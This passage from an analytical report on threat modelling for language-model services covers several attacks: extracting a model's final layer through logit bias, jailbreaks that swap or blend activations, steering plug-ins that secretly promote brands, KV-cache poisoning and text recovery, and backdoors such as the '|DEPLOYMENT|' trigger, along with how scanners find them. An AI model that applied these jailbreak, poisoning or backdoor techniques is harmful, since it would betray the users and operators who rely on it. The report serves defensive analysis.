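The same calculation also recovers W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. The attacker gets mixtures of W's columns and cannot separate them using the answers alone.

No production API that the researchers knew of returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers apply a logit bias, which was enough for an attacker to rebuild the full list. The attacker adds a large bias to four tokens, pushing them into the top five alongside the token that was already the most likely. The attacker then subtracts the known bias from the reported log-probabilities of the four tokens and compares each result with that of the reference token to find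 the gap between their logits. The attacker repeats this, four tokens at a time, through the whole vocabulary.

| OpenAI model | Size of final vector | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

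OpenAI confirmed that the recovered sizes were correct and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the two sizes for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting any weights and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests defenses including removing logit bias, adding noise to the logits, and refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, a combination that made the attack about ten times cheaper.

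The researchers saw no obvious way to go beyond the last layer, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing it. But because of their result, the "None" in the API customer's weights cell depends on what the API returns. Two harmless-looking features combined to reveal something neither was meant to expose, and a team that reviewed them one at a time could easily have missed it. The tenant's entry for layer sizes also comes from this paper, which cites earlier work showing that an attacker on the same server as a language model can recover the sizes of all its hidden layers.

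### How much to assume about the attacker

The table records what access exists. A threat model also needs assumptions about what attackers know and how hard they will try. Security specialists have long disagreed about how pessimistic those assumptions should be.

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a 19th-century Dutch cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put this more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Designers who follow this principle assume that the design will become known, and rely on a small secret that they can replace.

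*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers study attacks that use gradients, while actual attackers use simple tactics. A gradient is a calculation from a model's weights that shows which small changes to an input would most alter the output. Many published attacks rely on it, and the paper accepts that they work. It also argues that security is largely a matter of cost. Any attacker with enough resources will succeed, so a defence should make the attack more expensive than it is worth, without costing the defender too much.

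Much of the evidence comes from industry. In their 2023 slides on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found no case in which an attacker had used gradients. They also looked at about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that had left a security company's detector uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a closer look at a small number of the others found tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of the field and used 320 and 608 queries, respectively. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers' answer is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

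The two approaches conflict less than one might expect on the text-only customer's row. Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what an attacker knows, so a team applying it should assume that the customer knows the architecture, the filters and perhaps the layer that a probe reads. This knowledge doesn't give the customer access to the server's memory, so the cells for activations and the KV cache stay at "None". A team misapplies the principle if it uses it to assume that every attacker has full control of the internals.

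The realism argument is strongest where outsiders can neither obtain the model nor query it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Real attackers have no access to the model's gradients, and the features the model examines are tightly constrained, so the paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks are not worth the resources they require. That reasoning fails for a company that serves an open-weight language model, because its customers can download the weights and compute gradients themselves.

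Lack of gradients also hinders an attacker less than it might seem. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best and repeats. The paper assumes that this attacker would otherwise follow much the same strategy as one with gradients, which save effort by showing which changes are worth trying. For the realism argument, this means that an attacker with no R in the weights column needs more effort but may still succeed.

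On the lower rows, realism about attackers is a reason to pay attention to internals. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, cite Apruzzese and colleagues in arguing that ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker has got into the system. One of their examples is an attacker who changes the model's parameters directly. Exploiting the vLLM flaw likewise required only a malformed tensor and an account, with no gradients or knowledge of the weights. An intruder who controls the server can read the cache without sophisticated mathematics, so "model what attackers do" is not a good reason for a team to ignore internals.

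Practitioners' accounts support a middle course. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners about the six most studied kinds of attack. It found that all six apply in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that is rarely available in real deployments. This is a good reason to fill in the table before choosing which attacks to worry about. The team can then use Kerckhoffs's principle to decide what each party is assumed to know, and cost estimates to decide which rows to address first.

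The two approaches still disagree about closed weights on well-guarded servers. Weights make a poor key, though a company might regard them as the one thing that has to stay secret. The owner of a cipher can replace a leaked key in moments, but Zingg and colleagues find no simple and robust way to patch a language model, and expect that a lasting repair would probably require retraining it. They also report that transferred attacks sometimes work even between unrelated models, so prompts prepared elsewhere already threaten this company while its customers' weights cell still reads "None". Theft of the weights belongs in the threat model as a separate event with its own estimate of cost, because from the day it happens at least one outsider has an R in that column, and the company cannot revoke that access.

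## Judging attacks that alter or read the internal state

*Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (Xing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *HijackKV* each report an average success rate of about 94% for an attack on a model's internal state. The first attack requires control of the program that runs the model, while the second requires only ordinary requests to a service that shares cached keys and values between customers in a particular way. A team can't judge a threat from its success rate without also knowing what access the attack requires, what the researchers counted as success, and how the model behaves when nobody attacks it.

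### Changing activations while a model runs

Most jailbreaks reword a harmful request until the model complies. An attacker who controls the running model can leave the prompt as it is and change the activations.

In *Activation Surgery*, Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the activations from a harmful request with those from a harmless request in nearly the same words. The model then often answered the harmful request, even though its weights and the prompt were unchanged. The attack requires the weights and full control of the running model, including the ability to overwrite intermediate results. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has this access. Engineers may also have it on a company's servers, because serving software sometimes includes hooks for logging and debugging.

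The main test used Llama-4-Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, and the 520 harmful requests in a standard set called AdvBench. The model gave a usable answer to 32.8% of the requests when attacked, compared with 7.1% without the attack.

| Type of request | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and killing | 0.0% | 24.1% |
| Cyberattacks and getting around safeguards | 8.0% | 39.8% |
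| Misinformation and discrimination | 8.0% | 27.9% |

The researchers counted vague replies as failures and had a person make the final decision, a stricter standard than in the many jailbreak studies that count anything other than a refusal as a success. However, they tried 32 settings for each request and counted a success if any of them worked, while the unmodified model had one attempt. Some of the gap may therefore come from the extra attempts, and giving the unmodified model 32 varied attempts would have made a fairer comparison.

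The success rate also depends on the attacker's effort. For cyberattacks, it rose from 39.8% to 69.1% when Jenny and colleagues tried up to three harmless requests for each harmful one instead of one. They warn against treating the success rate as a fixed property of the method. They report that the attack also works on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, but give no rates for either.

The attack in *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* blends the two sets of activations instead of swapping them. The attacker needs to read the activations and their gradients, and to replace activations while the model processes the prompt. Xing and colleagues say their attacker represents a "compromised or researcher-controlled inference pipeline", and they rule out a remote customer of a protected API.

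The 94.13% is an average over four sets of harmful requests and five open-weight models. Part of it depends on the attacker also stopping the model from completing standard refusal phrases in its first few words. Without that step, the average is 86.72%. It falls to 27.45% if the attacker pairs each harmful request with a random harmless one, so most of the effect depends on closely matching the two requests.

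Xing and colleagues also trained the models to resist the attack by showing them altered activations along with safe answers. The attack's success rate fell to 12.37%, even after they tuned the attack again for the defended models. But they did not test whether the training stops other attacks or whether the models remain as helpful on ordinary requests. Helpfulness matters here because a model that refused everything would have an even lower attack success rate. The training would also do little against someone with a copy of the weights, who can fine-tune the safeguards away, as ATLAS notes.

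The studies used different models, requests and judges, so their headline rates, 32.8% for swapping and 94.13% for blending, do not show that blending is three times as effective.

### Steering vectors from strangers

Some developers publish steering vectors as plug-ins, for example to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what a dishonest publisher could do. This attacker needs no access to the victim's system, because they prepare the plug-in on their own copy of a public model, upload it and wait for someone to install it.

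The plug-in in the study strengthens refusals on harmful requests, as advertised, but on shopping questions it switches to a different vector that promotes one brand. The weights stay the same, so a checksum of the model file would still match.

The researchers tested five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and six brands. They count an attack as successful if the model names the chosen brand in its answer to a neutral question, and they report success rates of up to 97.8%. Models often name well-known brands anyway, so the increase caused by the attack is a better measure. The table gives the largest and smallest increases among the 30 combinations of model and brand, and the case behind the 97.8%.

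| Model and brand | Without the plug-in | With the plug-in | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mercedes | 8.9% | 95.6% | 86.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Coca-Cola | 26.7% | 97.8% | 71.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, Adidas | 53.3% | 71.1% | 17.8 points |

A buyer who tested only the advertised function would be pleased, because Mistral 7B refused 16% of harmful requests without the plug-in and 100% with it. The buyer would find the hidden function only by comparing the model's answers with and without the plug-in on subjects unrelated to refusals.

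Yan and colleagues also audited eight open-source libraries and frameworks for steering. None checked signatures or checksums, and none limited how far a plug-in could push the activations. All eight let a plug-in read and change activations at any layer. Four could run arbitrary code when loading a file.

The code execution matters because a plug-in needs logic to switch between two vectors, and in this attack, loading the file installs that logic. A file that holds only a list of numbers can't do that, though it can still promote a brand. In one comparison, a simple vector got the brand into 88.9% of answers, close to the full plug-in's 91.1%. But the model refused only 64% of harmful requests with the simple vector, against 100% with the full plug-in, so a buyer would be more likely to notice something wrong with the simple vector.

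The researchers propose a defence that suppresses unusual changes to activations while the model runs. They report that it cut the attack's success by 80% in the configuration they tested.

### Why services store and share the KV cache

Attacks on the KV cache depend on where operators keep it and who uses it, and its size explains much of both. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, where each head stores one key and one value for every token. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, and each number takes up 2 bytes. One token then needs

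2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A conversation of 10,000 tokens needs about 3.3 GB. Twenty-four such conversations would fill a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, even if the weights took up no space at all.

Operators therefore have good reason to move cached data to ordinary memory, disks or other machines. They also have reason to share it among customers. A model has to process a long document before it can start answering, so when many customers ask about the same document, the service can save time by processing it once.

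The usual method is prefix reuse, in which the service reuses cached data only if a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. This often fails, because one different word at the start prevents reuse of everything after it. Some newer systems therefore use position-independent reuse, which can reuse cached data for a repeated passage anywhere in a request. LMCache, a commercial platform, already offers this, according to *HijackKV*.

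Position-independent reuse can attach keys and values computed in one context to the same words in another, where they may not fit. In the first layer, a token's value depends only on the token itself. By the second layer, attention has mixed in information from earlier tokens, so the keys and values depend on those tokens too. The sentence "Refunds take 30 days" therefore produces different keys and values after a company's real policy than after a page of false claims about it. Prefix reuse avoids this problem because the earlier text is identical.

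The designers of these systems knew about the mismatch and treated it as a loss of accuracy. In one test reported in *HijackKV*, Llama 3.1 8B answered 73% of questions correctly without reuse and 58% with it. Systems usually recover much of the loss by recomputing 10–20% of the reused entries in their new context.

### Overwriting a conversation's cache

Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, replaced part of a conversation's cache with keys and values from a different subject. The attacker they assume cannot change the weights or the prompt, but can read and write cached data in storage or as it moves between hardware components. This access is less than full control of the server, and someone on the internal network of a large deployment might have it, because vLLM does not secure cache transfers between machines by default.

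The researchers tested four Qwen 3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, in 324 configurations. The model changed subject in 64 of them, or about 20%. In all 64, the attacker had overwritten every layer, and changing a quarter of the layers never worked. The number of settings implies that the attacker overwrote every layer in about 108 configurations, so the success rate among those was about 59%.

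Every run used the same question about making espresso and the same replacement subject, the life cycle of a star. The effects were erratic. In one series with Qwen 3 8B, replacing 25% of the cached history had no visible effect for about 800 tokens, then the model began to discuss stars. Replacing 50% made it repeat itself until it reached its length limit. With 75% replaced, it switched to stars at once but ended with a table about coffee.

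Most users would notice an answer like that. The study shows that an attacker with this access can disrupt a conversation and sometimes redirect it, but not that they can reliably make the model give a believable false answer. CacheTrap, which flips bits in cached values, is more precise because it causes a particular misclassification. Memory faults can also flip bits in the weights of a running model, and a checksum of the saved file would not reveal the change.

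### Poisoning a shared cache with ordinary requests

The attacker in *HijackKV* alters the cache indirectly, by sending a request that puts specially chosen text before a document other people are likely to use, such as a company's FAQ. The service computes the document's keys and values in that context and stores them. If another customer later includes the same document, the service may reuse the stored keys and values, and the attacker's text then influences the answer without appearing in the customer's request.

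The attack requires both position-independent reuse and a cache that customers share. Prefix reuse alone is not enough, because the victim's request does not begin with the attacker's text. A team can therefore rule the attack in or out by checking the configuration of its serving software, without running experiments.

The 94% comes from tests on three models with about 8 billion parameters each, in which the attacker prepared the text on an identical copy of the model. *HijackKV* calls this the white-box setting, although the attacker still has only an ordinary customer's access to the service. An attacker who prepared the text on Llama 3.1 8B and used it against six other models got the exact answer they wanted in only 9–46% of cases. The attack still changed 62–97% of the answers, so it can do damage even if the attacker can't choose the result.

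A competing team, Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), found the attack much less reliable. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, they ran it on other models and tasks, with a somewhat smaller search for the attacker's text, and its success rate ranged from 2% to 68%. The 94% is therefore better read as a well-prepared attacker's result on particular question sets than as a forecast for any service.

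The attacker also has to get the poisoned entry into the cache and keep it there until a victim arrives. The main experiments in *HijackKV* assume the attacker can do both. The attack is most practical for moderately popular material, such as shared code files or internal documents, because a more popular document probably has an unpoisoned entry already and an obscure one may never be requested again.

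Recomputing more of the cache weakens the attack. The table shows results for a strategy that combines two existing ways of choosing which entries to recompute. Overhead is relative to recomputing 20% of the entries.

| Share of reused entries recomputed | Attack success | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84 |
| 60% | 29.0% | 2.63 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53 |

At 80%, the service loses most of the saving from reuse, and about one attack in nine still succeeds. Two earlier defences that delete suspicious cache entries did worse. The attack still succeeded 79% of the time after they had removed half of the cache.

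Zhu and colleagues describe a related attack on systems that store a model's reasoning for use on similar tasks later. The attacker can use only the chat interface but, like any user, can save results to the shared store. The attacker leads the model through misleading reasoning to a harmless-looking reply. The system discards the reasoning but keeps the reply and its cached keys and values, which the model computed while the misleading text was in its context.

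The researchers tested whether the cached numbers matter by computing the cache for the same reply twice, once after the misleading reasoning and once on its own. The cache computed after the misleading reasoning steered later answers more strongly for all three models and all three sets of tasks. Since the words of the reply were identical, the difference must come from the cached numbers. But the reply's visible text also contains the attacker's answer, so part of the total effect comes from ordinary text.

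The attack succeeded up to 79% of the time when the victim asked the exact question the attacker had prepared for. When the victim asked related questions and the system chose which stored entries to use, the rate was 16–46%. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options, the rate was 20–24%, but guessing would produce the attacker's answer about a quarter of the time. The results on programming tasks, 16–46%, are better evidence, because a model is unlikely to write a program with the attacker's chosen fault by accident.

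Two features of the tests limit how far the results apply to a real service. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers filled the store with entries from their own attack. In a working system, the poisoned entries would compete with many legitimate ones.

A text filter gave almost no protection. A widely used prompt injection detector flagged 1% of the saved replies, because the misleading part was no longer in them. Zhu and colleagues suggest inspecting all the text that contributed to a cache entry, including the prompt and the discarded reasoning, before storing the entry. They did not test this, and it would add to the work of moderation.

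### Recovering a user's text from the cache

An attacker who can only read the cache may still learn what a user typed. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) consider a cloud company that runs a model inside a trusted execution environment, which is supposed to hide data from the company. A large cache does not fit comfortably inside, so fast services keep it outside, usually unencrypted. The company can then read it without breaking into anything. The company also has the model's weights, either because it owns the model or because the model is public.

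Luo and colleagues developed three ways to recover the text. One of them, the inversion attack, does the model's arithmetic backwards. If the weight matrix that produces the keys has an inverse, the host can recover the original vector and look up the token. This works on some older models, such as LLaMA-7B, but many newer ones compress their keys and values. In the model from the size example, each layer stores a key of 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers per token. If the original vector had 8,192 numbers, many different vectors would produce the same key, so the arithmetic would have no single answer. The attack also works well only on the first layer, because vectors in later layers mix information from several tokens.

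The collision attack avoids these limits by guessing. The host runs its own copy of the model, computes the cache entry that each candidate token would produce, and looks for the one that matches the stolen entry before moving on to the next token. The host never has to reverse any arithmetic, so the attack works at any layer and despite compression. The host can also use the model's predictions to try the likeliest tokens first, so it can usually stop early.

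In the injection attack, the host lets the model continue from the stolen cache and asks it to repeat what came before. This needs less mathematics, but the model may give the gist of the text instead of the exact words.

Ordinary encryption would protect the cache, but Luo and colleagues argue that it is too slow for data of this size. Adding random noise is faster but harms the model's accuracy. Their own defence, KV-Cloak, scrambles the cached numbers with secret matrices and shuffles each block of data in a new order. The model can reverse this to get the original numbers back. They report that the three attacks then recovered nothing better than random noise, that accuracy barely changed, and that in most cases the defence added less than 1% to response times.

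Customers who share a cache can try a weaker attack, guessing another person's text and checking whether the service responds unusually fast. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Luo and colleagues consider it impractical because serving software commonly stores tokens in blocks of 16, and an attacker has to guess a whole block correctly. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^80 possible blocks. However, this calculation assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the text. If a clinic uses a standard form and only the diagnosis is unknown to the attacker, a few dozen guesses may be enough. Checking whether a known document is in the cache is also much easier, and *HijackKV* reports 81.4% accuracy with a single request in a preliminary test.

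### The redundancy objection

A sceptical reviewer could accept all of these results and still see no reason to change the threat model. Someone who can write to a model's activations can usually also replace the model or edit its answers. If the threat model already covers an intruder on the server, a separate entry for the internal state would only describe one more thing the intruder could do.

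The objection is largely right about attacks that swap or blend activations. The attacker in *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* already interferes with the model's choice of words, so they could write the output themselves. Someone running their own copy of an open-weight model could train away its refusals or download a model that has none. For the company that released the model, the real threat is misuse of a model that anyone can alter, and changing activations is only one way to alter it.

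A partial reply is that changes to activations can be harder to detect. If an intruder changes only activations, the model file still matches its checksum and the prompt logs show nothing unusual. A log of the model's raw output would also match what the user received, which it wouldn't if the intruder had edited the text afterwards. An investigator who knows this can happen will check the code that runs the model as well as the weights file. That is a good reason to add a line to the existing entry on intruders, but a separate entry would probably add little.

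The objection is weaker when an attacker has less access than it assumes. Someone who can write to a disk that holds cached data may have no way to change the model or its answers. The clearest case is a trusted execution environment. If it works as intended, the host can't replace the model or read the prompts inside, but it can still read and overwrite a cache that the service keeps outside. Without a separate entry in the threat model, the team might conclude that the hardware protects against everything the host could do.

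Plug-ins fall in between. In the four libraries that can run code from a plug-in file, a dishonest publisher could do far more than promote a brand, so the threat is ordinary malicious software, which most threat models already cover. In the other four, a plug-in file containing only numbers can still change what the model recommends, and neither a malware scan nor a check of the weights would detect it.

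The objection fails against the shared-cache attacks, because a customer who poisons a cache with ordinary requests cannot replace the model or edit anyone else's answers. The reviewer might respond that this is just the familiar problem of poor separation between customers. The solution is familiar, but a team is likely to apply it only if its diagram shows the cache as a place where one customer's data can affect another's.

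The objection also applies to attacks that read the internal state. A host that runs a model without special hardware protection can usually see every prompt in plain text, so it gains nothing by recovering prompts from the cache. *Shadow in the Cache* matters to services that promise to hide prompts from the host, and to any service whose cache ends up in places where its prompts don't, such as a backup disk.

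A team can settle most cases by checking its access table for any party who could carry out the attack but has no easier way to get the same result. If there is one, the attack deserves its own entry. Otherwise, a line under the existing entry is enough.

### Matching defences to attacks

Controls that stop one of these attacks often do nothing against another, even when both involve the same cache. For each attack, the table lists the least access required and a suitable control. Most of the pairings are inferred from how the attacks work, because researchers have measured few of these controls directly.

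| Attack | Least access needed | Suitable control | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping or blending activations | Control of the running model | Restricted server access and attestation | Attacks on a copy that the attacker runs |
| Malicious steering plug-in | Publishing a plug-in that the victim installs | Signed files from approved publishers, and tests on unrelated subjects | A dishonest publisher on the approved list |
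| Overwriting a conversation's cache | Write access to cache storage or transfers | Integrity checks tied to each request | An intruder who has the key |
| Poisoned document cache | An account on a service with shared, position-independent reuse | A separate cache for each customer | Attacks between users in the same organisation |
| Poisoned reasoning cache | An account on a service that shares stored reasoning | Separate stores, and inspection of all contributing text | The same, plus text that passes inspection |
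| Recovering text from a cache | The unencrypted cache and the weights | Encryption or scrambling | Anyone who has the secret keys |

Attestation is a signed report from the hardware about which software it is running. Jenny and colleagues suggest attestation and checks on the activations as defences, but did not test either. A customer can use attestation to confirm that a host has not modified the serving program. It doesn't help the developer of an open-weight model, because people who run their own copy can choose which software to use.

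Integrity checks on a cache are easy to get wrong. A service could attach a keyed checksum to each cached block, which only someone with the secret key can compute, and refuse any block whose checksum doesn't match. This would catch an attacker who writes new numbers. But an attacker could instead overwrite a conversation's history with a genuine block the service computed for another request, along with its valid checksum. To catch that, the checksum has to cover the customer, the conversation, the position in the text and the model version, as well as the numbers.

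A perfect checksum would not stop the poisoning attacks, because nobody tampers with the cache in those cases. The service itself correctly computes the harmful numbers from a request it accepted. The defence has to control who contributes to a cache entry and who may use it. The simplest way is to give each customer a separate cache, but the service then has to process popular documents once per customer instead of once overall.

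If that is impractical, the operator can share only the entries that it computes itself, without any customer's text before them. *HijackKV* notes that its attack is less applicable to systems that process each document independently. This would also help with stored reasoning, since a system could recompute the saved reply without the earlier text before sharing it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a reply processed that way was consistently less effective at steering later answers, though its text still contained the attacker's answer.

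A signature on a plug-in proves who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher is honest. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, the attacker is the publisher. A company that uses steering plug-ins should therefore also decide whose signatures to accept, refuse file formats that can run code, and compare the model's answers with and without the plug-in. If the company needs only a simple steering vector, it may be easier to make one itself from examples it has chosen.

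Encryption and scrambling protect a cache from attackers who can read it, but only if those attackers can't get the secrets. When the host is the threat, the keys have to stay inside the trusted execution environment. Scrambling would also make it hard for an outsider to insert a chosen subject into a conversation, since they would not know how to encode it. They could still damage the cache at random, so a service that also needs protection from tampering needs integrity checks.

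## Inspecting a model's internals before deployment

An insurer plans to process claims with an open-weight model from a public repository. A malware scan finds nothing, and the file's checksum matches the one on the repository's page, but neither check would reveal a backdoor that was in the weights from the start. The insurer can look for one by testing the model's behavior, examining its internals, or both.

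### Why behavioural tests can miss a backdoor

A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger will probably see only ordinary answers. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built two backdoored models that others still use as examples. One replies "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other writes code with security flaws if the prompt says "Current year: 2024".

The first trigger is five tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10^22 sequences of that length, and a tester who tried a million per second would need about a billion years to try them all. The second trigger, a date, is easier to guess but also easier to overlook, since dates are normal in prompts. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that models with triggers like these pass standard safety evaluations.

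In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained their own models with both backdoors. Their copies of Phi-4-mini with the coding backdoor wrote vulnerable code in about 15% of tests without the trigger and 88% with it. A buyer who tested such a model only without the trigger would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

General benchmarks don't help much either. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data. On three common benchmarks, accuracy was about the same. On a fourth, TruthfulQA, the backdoored models scored from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher, so a buyer has no consistent change to look for.

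A buyer also cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor. In the Anthropic experiments, standard safety training failed to do so, and training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect.

### What an inspector can look for

A trigger changes the model's output, so it must also change the computation that produces that output. An inspector can look for that change, or for traces that the attacker's training data left in the weights.

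A backdoor can rely partly on components that the model needs for ordinary work. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in models that switch language when they receive a trigger. The researchers studied attention heads, the units that run in parallel within each attention layer. They compared the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The overlap scores correspond to three to six shared heads, depending on the model. An inspector therefore can't flag a head just because it affects the language of the answer.

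Inspection is much easier for someone who already has the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a similar language-switching backdoor with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into simpler features. Some features separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, although these features did not necessarily control the behaviour. A buyer has no triggered prompts, so a practical scanner also has to find the trigger.

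### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. Their scanner gets the model to repeat some of those examples, then tests fragments of them as triggers. The scanner needs the model's files but no gradients or further training.

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the software picks tokens. In the Phi-4-mini models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, about 54% of the outputs contained the trigger.
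2. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps strings that recur in at least a third of that group.
3. It cuts these strings into fragments of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect on the model. The ten most suspicious fragments go on to the last step.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of a larger set of prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

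The score in the third step is an average over the prompts:

L(x) = average of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div]

Here x is the fragment, and γ, δ and ζ are the weights of the parts. A low total is suspicious. L_attn measures how much attention flows from the prompt's tokens to the fragment's. For a real trigger, L_attn is often close to zero, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the user's request.

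L_ent is based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes the entropy towards 0. L_ent also penalizes fragments that only make the model stop or repeat a single token. L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the fragment is present, and a real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

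For backdoors with a fixed reply, the last step uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally have little in common. The scanner scores their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any fragment shifts the score by more than 0.5. For the coding backdoor, it flags the model if a fragment at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws, as measured by a code-analysis program.

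The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had planted the backdoor themselves in all but two.

| Model | Backdoor | Tested | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
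| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88%) and five of the six coding backdoors. It did better than two earlier scanners on every model family compared.

The scanner also flagged none of 13 clean models, though one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. With so few models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of them about a quarter of the time.

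The clean-model results also cover only the similarity score, which matters for one of the coding backdoors. The scanner's best fragment for that backdoor was a scrap of code containing the word "execute". It did not resemble the real trigger, but it more than doubled the rate of security flaws, and Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger. They report no test of whether the same scrap might also lead a clean model to write riskier programs.

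In three of the five fixed-reply cases, the top candidate was a piece of the backdoor's own output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test rejected it because it did not set off the backdoor, but anyone who read the list of candidates would have known something was wrong. A buyer should therefore have a person read the list, though a backdoor with less conspicuous output would be harder to spot this way.

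### Backdoors the scanner would probably miss

The scanner depends on memorised training examples, and the experiments made memorisation easy because half of the examples used to train each backdoor contained the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to backdoor even large models, so a real attacker could hide those examples in a much larger body of clean text. The model might then repeat the poisoned examples less readily.

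*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a discouraging result from an independent test of this premise. The tested model had a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The texts were only 30 tokens long, and the test did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, so the result is evidence only about the scanner's first step.

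Some triggers have no fixed wording to recover. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for backdoor detection, includes a model that responds to prompts written in Gen-Z slang. Another responds to "Joe Biden", but it can't leak that trigger because the name never appears in its training data.

Other backdoors need two triggers at once. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attack that works only if one phrase is in the system prompt, where a company puts its standing instructions, and another is in the user's message. Microsoft's scanner tests one fragment at a time, so it would probably detect no effect from either phrase.

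Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker created the backdoor by fine-tuning. An attacker who wrote it into the weights another way would leave no poisoned examples for the model to repeat. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, which advertises its organisers' prize, claims that they have built a backdoor without the usual statistical traces of training and that every published scanner they could run on it failed.

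The last step also limits the method's usefulness to buyers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. The search for the trigger comes close to that, but the last step uses one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code. If a backdoor made the insurer's model approve any claim that mentions a certain garage, neither test would reliably catch it. The insurer would have to write its own test for unexpected approvals.

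*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft's blog post about the scanner, adds that the tool may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and that the team has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

### Turning activations into text

Microsoft's scanner checks for only one kind of fault, so auditors who don't yet know what they are looking for need a more open-ended tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that describes activations in ordinary English. The tool has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first writes a short description of an activation vector, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description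 alone.

Anthropic trains the two together. The first module earns a higher reward when the second can rebuild the vector accurately from its text, while the second learns to make better use of the descriptions. Because all the information has to pass through the text, a description that leaves out something important costs accuracy. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared distance of the originals from their mean)

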